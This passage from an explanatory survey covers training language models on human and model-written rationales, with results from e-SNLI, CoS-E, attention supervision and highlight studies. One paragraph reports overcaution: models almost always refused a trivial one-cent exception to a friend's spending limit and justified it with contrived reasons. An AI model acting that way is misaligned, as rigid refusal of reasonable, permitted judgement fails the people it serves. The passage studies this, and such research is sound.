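| Two networks | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Two networks, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The answer-first model lost almost no accuracy by learning to explain, but most of its explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. For the answer-first model, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly. The two-network design produced better explanations, especially when attention let the explanation-writing network look back at individual words, but it lost over two points of label accuracy.

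The order of answer and explanation may not be why the explanations were better. Camburu and colleagues chose the answer-first model for its label accuracy, but they trained and chose the explanation-generating networks in the two-network design based only on their explanations.

They took the two-network result as a reason to trust more that a correct label is based on the right reasons. This argument is weakened by their finding that a network given only the human explanations identified the label 96.83% of the time. Wording such as "does not imply" strongly suggests that a pair is neutral, regardless of the rest of the explanation. The second network could therefore pick the right label from the wording of an explanation even when its content is wrong, and its labels were correct more often than the explanations they came from.

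Correct explanations are hard to produce by shortcut. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right but wrote only about 7 correct explanations. This made explanations look like a possible defence against spurious correlations.

Training on explanations also changed how the network represented sentences in general. When Camburu and colleagues reused its sentence vectors on ten other language tasks, it did significantly better than the labels-only network on four and worse on one. A control network trained to reproduce its input sentences instead of explanations did worse on six, so practice at generating text can't explain the improvement.

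The answer-first model, trained on SNLI sentences derived from image captions, explained its answers poorly on other datasets. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing, it labelled 57% of pairs correctly, but only 1.92% of its explanations for those pairs were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic. On SICK-E, another set of sentence pairs, 30.64% of such explanations were correct.

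Rajani and colleagues also used two networks for the commonsense questions in CoS-E, but gave the second the question as well as the explanation. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, on 7,610 questions with human explanations. It received a question and its answer choices, followed by "commonsense says", and generated an explanation of up to 20 tokens. BERT then received the question and explanation with each choice. Its accuracy on development questions was 72.6% with these explanations and 63.8% without any.

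The gain disappeared on a harder version of the questions, with five choices instead of three. BERT scored 55.7% with generated explanations and 56.7% without them. Rajani and colleagues found that many explanations contained the right answer but BERT still chose a different one. For example, the explanation for a question about where to store spare linens near one's socks correctly named the dresser drawer.

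The explanations did affect BERT's answers, however. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, its accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% it reached without explanations. Written explanations can thus make a model's answers more or less accurate, and training a model to rely on them also makes it vulnerable to bad ones.

To test what the explanations conveyed to people, Rajani and colleagues showed 400 of them without the question and asked participants to choose an answer. Participants matched the model's choice 42% of the time. With human explanations, they matched the human answer only slightly more often, 52% of the time. They also scored 42% on explanations that GPT wrote after being told the answer, so knowing the answer did not make its explanations more informative.

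### What imitation teaches

Many of GPT's explanations use the phrase "the only thing that", as in "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing" and "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar". Both statements are fluent but false. Rajani and colleagues had deleted human explanations that merely called the answer "the only option" that was correct and had annotators write new ones, but the model still produced explanations with this pattern.

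Camburu and colleagues' models learned similar patterns. Annotators often explain a contradiction by pointing out that someone can't do two things at once. For a pair about a doctor looking through medical manuals and a man eating, one model wrote that a person cannot look at "a medical and a book at the same time". The label was correct and the explanation had the usual form for that label, but it made no sense.

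The training loss encourages models to favor common phrases. A phrase that occurs in thousands of explanations is easy to predict, so learning it reliably lowers the loss. The words that express the reasoning are much harder to learn because they differ from one example to the next.

Models can also learn how much to say. The e-SNLI annotators had an incentive to be brief, and when explaining why one sentence followed from another, they often gave only one of several necessary reasons. In the final dataset, Camburu and colleagues judged 19.55% of explanations for such pairs wrong or incomplete, compared with 7.26% for neutral pairs. One of their trained models labelled a pair correctly but gave only one of the three reasons needed, arguably the easiest.

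### From human-written to model-written rationales

Writing explanations takes people far longer than choosing labels. As language models improved, researchers increasingly had large models write the explanations and trained smaller models on them. Chen and colleagues report that models with over 100 billion parameters can write useful explanations after seeing only a few examples. Researchers commonly discard any explanation that ends in a wrong answer, but a faulty argument can still reach the right answer and pass this check. The explanations also carry over the biases of the model that wrote them.

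Some training data contain human reasoning collected by a model. *MUSE* (2026) uses a language model to extract problems, solutions and rationales from scientific papers, then trains another model on them. The reasoning comes from the people who wrote the papers, and they did not have to annotate anything.

Reinforcement learning does not require a target explanation. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, a model writes several responses to the same question, and each receives a reward. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four responses reach the right answer and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses score +1 and the others −1. Training then makes every token in the correct responses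 more likely, including the tokens of their explanations, whether or not a person would have given those explanations.

### Accuracy and calibration on 18 tasks

By 2025, many developers were adding rationales by default when training smaller models. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they should, using 18 datasets in seven categories: mathematics, common sense, sentiment and topic classification, paraphrase, natural language inference, word meaning, and pronoun reference.

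For each dataset, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write rationales for 20,000 training examples. It had up to ten attempts at each example, and they kept only rationales that led to the right answer. They then trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, to write the rationale followed by the answer. They trained another copy on the answers alone, with the same settings.

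Rationales reduced accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, and they also helped on two sets of school science questions. The losses were usually smaller. On QQP, a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, or 4.7 after a search for better training settings.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They sampled ten responses to each question, took the most common answer and used its share as the confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten meant a confidence of 0.7. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model answers 60 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% right, and another 40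 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60% right, its error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

On 12 of the 18 tasks, models trained with rationales were better calibrated than models trained on answers alone. The table shows the average error on the five tasks with the largest improvement.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

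Training on answers alone made the model badly overconfident on these tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that once such a model answers its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. When the training data includes rationales, most of the loss comes from tokens outside the answer.

Gains in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks, partly for an arithmetic reason. A model that is 60% confident but right only 10% of the time has a gap of 0.5 between its confidence and its accuracy. Raising its accuracy to 60% closes that gap even if its confidence stays the same.

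Zhu and colleagues attribute both gains to task difficulty. Rationales helped most on tasks where the answers-only model did worst and where LLaMA-2 itself wrote the longest rationales. Some relation with the first measure is inevitable, since a model that is already 95% accurate can't gain 40 points. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales, their third measure of difficulty, did not predict the gains.

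Replacing the rationales for three tasks with meaningless tokens of the same length brought accuracy back to about the level of training on answers alone. The fall in accuracy therefore came from the content of the rationales, not from having text before the answer.

Zhu and colleagues then examined 100 questions that only the answers-only model got right. In 57 of them the rationale was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it mostly repeated the question. In the other two, the answer contradicted the rationale. In one question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because someone wakes up late, and the model had to identify that person. It wrote that "the other person" wakes up late and answered Hunter. They describe such output as copying the form of reasoning without reasoning.

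GPT-4o judged 359 of 360 sampled training rationales to be helpful, and a human reviewer overruled its one objection. Rationales that seem sound individually can evidently still teach a small model a worse way to answer.

The pattern also held for three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, when stronger models wrote the rationales, and when training covered several tasks at once. All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the effects may differ in size in current models. Zhu and colleagues did not test human-written rationales, because collecting enough of them would have cost too much.

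### What human-written explanations still add

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) compared human explanations with ones written by four language models. They gave the explanations to four BERT-type classifiers as extra input, during both training and testing, on 840 pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from the HealthFC dataset. This is narrower than a direct comparison, which would train the same model to write human explanations in one run and model-written ones in another.

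On the e-SNLI pairs, human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points compared with no explanations. The best model-written explanations, from GPT-4o mini, raised it by 19 points. On HealthFC, model-written explanations did better than the human ones, which came from medical experts.

Human explanations may have helped the classifiers more on e-SNLI simply because they gave away the label. Camburu and colleagues had shown that human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal it, whereas Dhaini and colleagues told the language models not to hint at it. The classifiers also had the explanations at test time, so the comparison shows which explanations contain more usable information, not which are better for training a model to write its own.

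Human explanations are more clearly useful for tasks that call for judgement and have no answer key. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people and a range of language models when to make an exception to a rule. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. While 92.3% of the people would buy it, the models almost always refused to exceed such limits.

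DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned models on human answers. Training on yes-or-no decisions brought the models closer to people in some cases, but training on decisions with full explanations worked much better. Fifty explanations were enough for OpenAI models, and the effect carried over to scenarios unrelated to the one used in training.

The experiment shows that reasons add something to labels, but it didn't test whether people must write them, because no condition used model-written explanations. The models' own reasons would have been a poor substitute here, though. When DiSorbo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to weigh consequences, it still produced the argument that spending the extra cent could upset the friend.

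Prompting differs from training because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason before answering, calibration usually improved but accuracy again fell on some tasks. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025), annotators settled disagreements over whether one concept was essential to another and wrote down 314 reasons. Adding guidelines and reasoning from these sessions to the instructions raised the F1 score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.62 to 0.71. But when rationales were used as worked examples in the prompt, human-written ones had mixed effects and model-written ones helped more reliably.

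### How researchers score written explanations

Token F1 can compare a model's highlight with an annotator's, but two good written explanations may share hardly any words. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a text shares with human references. Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model scored 22.40 against human explanations, almost the same as the 22.51 for other human explanations, but only about a third of the model's explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task.

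Researchers who use e-SNLI usually check 50 to 100 explanations by hand, according to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023). Such small samples give only rough figures. For example, a result of 35% from 80 explanations has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Newer measures compare meanings instead of exact words. BERTScore, for example, matches the vectors that a language model assigns to the words in each text. Dhaini and colleagues compared four language models, whose e-SNLI explanations all received similar BERTScores, between 0.872 and 0.885. They report that greater similarity to human explanations generally went with larger gains in accuracy, but there were exceptions. Showing GPT-4o mini some human explanations made its own more similar to them, but the resulting gain in accuracy fell from 19 points to 17.

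Language models can also judge explanations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge in *MUSE* gave rationales extracted from papers 4.84 for coherence and 4.70 for grounding in the source, but only 3.12 for completeness and 2.83 for specificity. With a single overall score, readers can miss the difference between text that reads well and text that explains a lot.

Developers can train models directly on automatic scores. A reward model learns to predict which response people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general reward models can judge explanations of offensive posts. A good explanation often has to state the stereotype behind the post, because highlighting a word like "ginger" doesn't tell a reader that people use it to insult redheads.

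SBIC-Explain is a dataset of 370,788 explanations that four language models wrote for 30,899 posts. The posts come from an existing collection in which annotators had recorded whether each post was offensive, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Each model wrote three explanations per post: one from the text alone, one from the text and the human judgement of offensiveness, and one from both of these plus the target group and stereotype.

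The next table shows how often the explanation with more context ranked higher. The human figures are for offensive posts in a sample of 200. ArmoRM and URM are general reward models, and the judges are the four language models that wrote the explanations.

| Comparison | People | ArmoRM | URM | Judges | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness label over text alone | 48% | 62% | 58% | 19% | 73% |
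| Full context over text alone | 60% | 49% | 44% | 18% | 87% |
| Full context over offensiveness label | 59% | 28% | 23% | 11% | 79% |

People tended to prefer explanations written with full context, but the reward models usually scored these below explanations written with only the offensiveness label. Vecchi and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches reward models to penalise sensitive language even when it is necessary for the explanation. Consistent with this, sanitised versions of the explanations received rewards 37% higher on average.

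Vecchi and colleagues' own model, HARM, learns new weights for ArmoRM's separate scores for qualities such as coherence and truthfulness. Its high results should be read cautiously, because they trained and tested it on the same assumption that more context is better. People's rankings fit this assumption much less consistently. For offensive posts, only 21% matched the assumed order in full, compared with the 17% expected from random ranking.

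A system trained with a general reward model to explain moderation decisions could learn to leave out the stereotype that makes a post offensive. Vecchi and colleagues have not tested this, since they use HARM only to score finished explanations.

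## Do models trained on human rationales predict better?

Training on human highlights reduced the errors of Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 classifier by about a third. Results with neural networks have been much less consistent. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, human rationales usually change accuracy by no more than a few points and sometimes lower it. The gains tend to be larger when labelled examples are scarce or when the test data come from a different source (out-of-domain data). However, supervising a model's attention with randomly chosen words often produces similar gains.

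### When an explanation can add anything

Hase and Bansal (2021) argue in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that an explanation can improve a model by supplying information missing from both the input and the model's parameters, or by clarifying the task. For example, if the question is how long it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie, the fact that the cities are 400 km apart by road is new information, while an instruction to give travel times by car clarifies the task. Large language models already store a lot of knowledge and can often infer the task from the input, so for some tasks people may have nothing useful to add.

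Hase and Bansal classify the training methods by whether they use explanations as targets, priors or inputs. A self-rationalising model uses them as targets because it learns to write them. An explanation loss uses them as a prior, a preference for some parameter values over others. None of the studies they reviewed had improved accuracy by using written explanations as targets, so they used them as inputs. Their system looks up explanations that people gave for similar training examples and adds them to the new text. It never retrieves an example's own explanation, which might reveal the label.

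One experiment used an artificial task in which each input is a row of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. The first number in the row, called the index, determines two pairs of numbers, and the second selects which pair to count. For a row that starts with 962 and 1, the explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which gives the index followed by the two pairs. The 1 selects the first pair, so the label is 1 if the row has more 80s than 40s. Without explanations, a model must work out the pairs for 500 indexes from ten examples of each.

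RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, labelled 62% of rows correctly without explanations and over 98% with retrieved ones. Without explanations, training on ten times as much data raised its accuracy only to 87%. But when the task had just a few indexes, each with many examples, RoBERTa inferred the rules from the labels, and supplying the right pairs made no difference.

Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations could steer RoBERTa away from a false clue. In this version, the irrelevant pair always indicated the same answer as the relevant pair during training, but only half the time during testing. Accuracy was about 75%, the score a model would get by answering 1 whenever either pair indicated 1. Giving RoBERTa only the two relevant numbers did not help, even after the researchers removed the correlation from the training data. A person would take those numbers as an instruction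 to count them, but the input doesn't state that instruction. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its writer does.

Retrieved explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on three real datasets. With all the training data, accuracy on e-SNLI was 91.4% with explanations and 91.1% without. On SemEval and TACRED, two datasets about relationships between people or things named in a sentence, the differences were −0.03 and 0.3 points. These two had only 203 and 169 explanations for many thousands of examples. By comparison, doubling the number of labeled TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

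Hase and Bansal draw six conditions for success from the artificial task. The explanation must help the model infer something it could not infer as well from the input alone, it must be relevant to other examples, and the model must be able to learn how to interpret it. The other three conditions concern retrieval. An easily computed feature must link new inputs to old explanations; when the researchers removed the index from the rows, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The classifier and the retrieval component must also each work reasonably well before the other starts training. The first three conditions apply equally to highlights and explanation losses.

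### Small gains on familiar data

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan measured how much useful information human highlights contain before training on them. They trained BERT on full texts, then tested it on only the words people had marked. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, this raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, accuracy was about the same as with the full text, and on e-SNLI it was lower.

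Highlights with missing words were much less useful than highlights with extra ones. On MultiRC, deleting about 40% of the marked words eliminated the advantage over the full text, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did far less harm. Some highlights were misleading. BERT gave a wrong answer with about a quarter of all highlights, and in roughly a quarter of those cases it would have been right with the full text.

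The researchers then trained select-then-predict pipelines on the highlights. To favour complete selections, they tried penalising missed marked words more heavily and, on MultiRC and FEVER, selecting whole sentences. They also tried tagging words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unselected ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best combination on each dataset.

| Dataset | BERT, labels only | Standard pipeline with highlights | Best modified version |
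|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The standard pipeline did worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. The modified versions did better on all three, although the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. The best version for each dataset came from a search over 72 variants, or 36 for e-SNLI, so the search may account for some of the improvement. All three best versions use tags, so they lose the pipeline's guarantee that the predictor sees only the selected words.

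Because some highlights mislead the model, Carton and colleagues tried training only on those that lead it to the right answer. This had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because it left fewer highlights to learn from.

### Data from other sources

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer built for long texts, to classify sentiment on SST, a dataset of short snippets from film reviews. A model that relies on spurious correlations can still score well on data that resembles its training data, so they tested it on product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp and full-length film reviews. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

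| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Attention, squared error | 94.7% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

Highlights hardly affected accuracy on SST, but they raised it by more than five points on full film reviews with two of these methods. That gain is uncertain because the three runs with labels only had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The standard deviation was 1.3 points when highlights guided the gradients through absolute error, so supervision may have helped mainly by preventing an occasional bad run.

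The best loss depended on the task. Order loss did worst on the reviews, but it did best when Joshi and colleagues trained on e-SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, raising the F1 score from 46 to 55. On e-SNLI itself, F1 rose from 76 to 79, so training on highlights can also help with familiar data when the starting point is weak. (RoBERTa's 91% accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment left much less room.)

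Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, test examples that people edited slightly to change the right label, for instance by replacing "great" with "awful". A model that relies on incidental features tends to miss these edits. On sentiment, accuracy was 3.3 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals when the model was trained only on labels, and 1.3 points lower when it was trained with highlights and absolute error.

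Kamp and colleagues looked for similar gains in BERT and three models of roughly its size, the newer ModernBERT and two that read only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They supervised attention in the last layer on 14 tasks. Average F1 rose on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across runs on 5 of those tasks for BERT, 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

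BERT gained most on out-of-domain data. Highlights raised its F1 for detecting arguments by 14% in relative terms on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. None of the other three models improved on unfamiliar topics. Kamp and colleagues added the attention loss to the classification loss without tuning its weight, so tuning it might have helped the other models more.

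### Written explanations and false clues

Some spurious correlations in natural language inference are easy to spot. In the SNLI dataset, for example, sentence pairs that mention someone sleeping are usually contradictions, because annotators often contradicted a scene by saying that the person in it was asleep. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) collected 333 "hard" test pairs in which such clues point to the wrong label.

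Six language models were trained on the human explanations in e-SNLI to give an answer and then an explanation, and were compared with the same models trained on answers alone. The table shows how many percentage points training on explanations added to accuracy on the hard pairs, averaged over five runs. A dash means the difference was within the margin of error.

| Model | Parameters | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
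|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 140 million | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| T5-base | 220 million | – | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | +3.6 | +1.3 | – |
| BART-large | 400 million | +2.0 | – | – |
| T5-large | 770 million | – | – | – |
| GPT2-large | 774 million | +3.6 | – | – |

Explanations helped four of the six models when training data were scarce, but with more data they mostly had no effect or did harm. Hase and Bansal's account is consistent with the shrinking benefit, since a model with enough labelled examples can learn from them what it would have learned from the explanations. Their account doesn't explain why some models relied more on false clues when trained with explanations than with labels alone.

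Within each family of models, the larger one generally gained more or lost less. But all six are tiny by current standards, so the experiment cannot show whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. The results were also less clear on commonsense questions, where most gains on the hard examples were within the margin of error.

Ross, Peters and Marasović then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. They shuffled the explanations so that each example came with one written for a different example, and trained BART-large on 1,000 of these examples. This lowered accuracy on the hard pairs by 2.5 points, whereas training with the correct explanations had raised it by 2.0. Three other models showed a similar pattern, so learning to write just any fluent explanation was not enough to produce the benefit.

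### Random words as a control

Highlights need the same kind of check, and Herrewijnen and colleagues ran one for attention supervision. For each training text, they randomly highlighted as many words as people had marked, avoiding the human-marked words where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets: film reviews, short review snippets, hate speech posts, and comments for or against a political topic. They used 100, 200, 500 or all of the training examples and averaged the results over three runs.

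The researchers expected human highlights to help more than random words, but random words often helped about as much. The next table gives BERT's F1 after training on 500 film reviews. When BERT was trained on the labels alone, its F1 was 0.74. F1 is averaged over the labels here, so a classifier that always chose the same label would score about 0.33 if the two labels were equally common.

| Explanation loss | Human highlights | Random words |
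|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On 200 short snippets, BERT scored only 0.37 without supervision from highlights, which is close to what a classifier would get by giving every text the same label. With four of the five losses, it scored between 0.84 and 0.89, whether the highlights were human or random. Supervision therefore seems to have kept training from failing, even when the highlighted words weren't meaningful.

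Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a target unrelated to the label acts as noise, which makes it harder for a neural network to overfit, or lower its training loss by memorising individual examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts, so that nothing in a text predicted its label and a model could lower the classification loss only by memorising. Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Neither model began to overfit when its attention was supervised, and the curves for human and random highlights looked much alike.

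In a further control, a penalty that encourages the model to spread attention evenly over all words gave about the same F1 as no supervision, so not every restriction on attention helps. The random target's variation from text to text may matter, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

Attention supervision could also hurt performance. It improved results on out-of-domain data for every dataset except HateXplain, which covers hate speech, but when DeBERTa trained on all the film reviews, supervision made it worse on reviews from elsewhere. With squared error and human highlights, its F1 on a set of consumer product reviews fell from 0.64 to 0.35. Using random words instead of the human highlights had the same effect.

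These results change how to read earlier experiments that compared training on highlights with training on labels alone, such as those by Joshi and colleagues and by Kamp and colleagues. Such comparisons cannot separate the benefit of what people know from the side effects of an extra loss. Written explanations look different, since shuffling them removed the benefit. But shuffled explanations and random highlights are not equivalent controls, because a self-rationalising model has to produce the irrelevant text one token at a time, while a random highlight only slightly shifts some attention weights.

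### When punctuation gives away the label

Human highlights had a clearer advantage when Herrewijnen and colleagues added a false clue to the data. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews, replacing every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in the positive reviews they altered, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in the negative ones. A model could then label the altered reviews by their punctuation alone.

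They tested each model on reviews with the same clue, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the clue flipped, so that positive reviews had question marks. Models that rely on punctuation should fail the flipped test, and the models trained without supervision mostly did. The table shows each model's F1 on that test with the loss they had found promising for it.

| Model and loss | Reviews altered | No supervision | Random words | Human highlights |
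|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| | 50% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| | 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| BERT, squared error | 25% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| | 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The random highlights never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of supervision drew attention away from the punctuation. The extra benefit of human highlights must come from the text they drew attention to. With human highlights, raising λ also improved scores on the flipped test.

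Still, the size of the advantage is uncertain. In DeBERTa's 25% condition, the standard deviations across three runs were 0.26 without supervision, 0.34 with random words and 0.24 with human highlights, all larger than the gap between 0.52 and 0.73. With order loss in the same condition, random words scored slightly higher than human highlights (0.74 against 0.71). The pattern across many settings is stronger evidence for human highlights than any one of these figures.

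With 75% of training reviews altered, BERT failed the flipped test almost completely under every kind of supervision, but human highlights substantially improved its performance on unaltered reviews. Its F1 on those reviews was 0.55 without supervision, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human highlights. The highlights had evidently taught BERT something about the words in the reviews, but it still relied on the planted punctuation marks whenever they were present.

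Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to test whether the trained models relied more on the words people had highlighted. They measured how often a highlighted word scored higher than an unhighlighted one, with 0.5 expected by chance. For BERT trained on all the short snippets with KL divergence, training on human highlights raised this figure from 0.49 to 0.83 for attention weights, but the SHAP figure fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across all their experiments with BERT, closer agreement between attention and highlights did not go with closer agreement between SHAP and highlights. For DeBERTa on HateXplain, the SHAP figure rose from 0.57 to about 0.7, but it rose nearly as much when the model was trained on random words instead of the highlighted ones.

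Even in the punctuation experiment, where the models' behaviour did change, their SHAP scores hardly changed. Either the supervision only slightly changed what the models based their predictions on, or SHAP did not detect the change. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar mismatch with other attribution methods.

### Which rationales are worth collecting, and what they cost

Sufficiency, which measures how well a model does with the highlight alone, might be an easy way to identify the highlights most useful for training. Kamp and colleagues expected models to gain most from training on highlights that were nearly sufficient by themselves. BERT's results leaned that way, but with only six datasets, the correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

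For individual texts, the relation was mostly reversed. Models tended to label texts correctly more often when showing them only the highlight lowered their confidence. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how the surrounding words affect the output more than how informative the highlight is. The score was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to predict which words people would mark. Carton and colleagues' attempt to train only on useful highlights failed too, so there is no proven way to filter rationales after collecting them.

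The evidence is more helpful on how to collect rationales. Kamp and colleagues compared two versions of the HateXplain highlights, and keeping every word that any annotator marked mostly gave better results than keeping only the words that all of them marked. For Pythia and ModernBERT, the fuller version brought the largest relative gain of all 14 tasks. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones, so it makes sense to ask annotators to mark generously and to keep the words they disagree about.

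The effect of training on written explanations depends on what they explain. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained BART-large on 1,000 commonsense questions with explanations from the ECQA dataset. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points over a baseline of 48.3%. Explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and combining the two kinds lowered it by 2.3. The last two types of text are about twice as long as the first, but they still lowered accuracy when cut to the same maximum length.

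Projects can also reduce annotation work by explaining only some of their examples. Joshi and colleagues highlighted 5% of the SST training set, choosing snippets in which even the top-scoring words got low scores from an ordinary model. Accuracy on full film reviews was 96.5%, compared with 95.5% when every snippet had a highlight. A random 5% gave 92.4%, but a random 50% gave 89.8%, no better than labels alone. There is no obvious reason why ten times as many highlights should help less, which suggests that differences of this size partly reflect chance.

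Joshi and colleagues took some highlights from a word list, which is cheaper than having annotators make them. Models trained on the word-list highlights did slightly better on out-of-domain reviews than models trained on annotators' highlights, but worse on contrast sets and on tests of specific language skills.

Joshi and colleagues timed 178 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to estimate how long human highlighting takes. On average, labelling a snippet took 141 seconds, highlighting one that already had a label took 110, and doing both took 263, or 1.9 times as long as labelling alone. That ratio is within the range that Zaidan and colleagues had found for most of their annotators.

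Joshi and colleagues then started with 1,000 labelled snippets and compared ways of using more annotation time. Half an hour of adding highlights improved accuracy on out-of-domain reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling new snippets. By their conversion, that is about 49 highlights compared with about 1,850 labels. The benefit of adding highlights soon levelled off, and with more than about five hours available, collecting new snippets with both labels and highlights worked better. The comparison did not include random highlights, which take no annotation time, so it doesn't show how much of the time saved depended on people choosing the words.

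## Do the explanations describe the model better, or only look more human?

An explanation loss rewards agreement with human highlights, so training on it improves plausibility by construction. To test whether the explanations are also more faithful, researchers have to apply attribution methods not used in training, or change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

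### When only the top layer changes

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird to classify sentiment on the SST film-review snippets, with 15 runs of each method. They compared three guided attributions: attention in the top layer, attention rollout, and input × gradient. They also examined the trained models with ALTI and DecompX, which trace how much each word contributes to the vectors in later layers. Both are too slow and use too much memory for training, so no model had been trained to satisfy them. One version of DecompX also traces contributions through the classification head, which turns the final vector into label probabilities.

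AUC, the measure of plausibility, is roughly the percentage of the time a highlighted word scores above an unhighlighted one. Random scores would give 50. Each column of the table is a method for scoring the words.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classification head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
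| Highlights guide top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Highlights guide rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Highlights guide input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Supervising top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the highlights, from 35.6 to 78.6. Among the other methods, only ALTI rose noticeably, by 5.5 points. DecompX stayed at about 58, and rollout and input × gradient did not change either. The pattern was similar on Yelp reviews that the researchers annotated themselves, where the AUC of top-layer attention rose from 51.9 to 69.7 and that of input × gradient fell from 51.5 to 50.7.

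Ferreira and colleagues also compared how the models ranked the words in each text, because an average like AUC could stay the same while individual scores changed. They compared the rankings produced by explanation methods that had not guided training. In most cases, the rankings for a model with supervised attention and an ordinary model were as similar as those for two ordinary models trained from different random starts.

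This is possible because the top layer only mixes vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Suppose it gives 0.9 of its attention to the position of "hate" and 0.1 to the position of "movie", which nearly matches a highlight of "hate". Suppose also that the vector at "hate" by then consists of 20% "hate" and 80% "movie", and the vector at "movie" of 10% "hate" and 90% "movie". The shares of the original words in the final vector are then

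- "hate": 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19
- "movie": 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81

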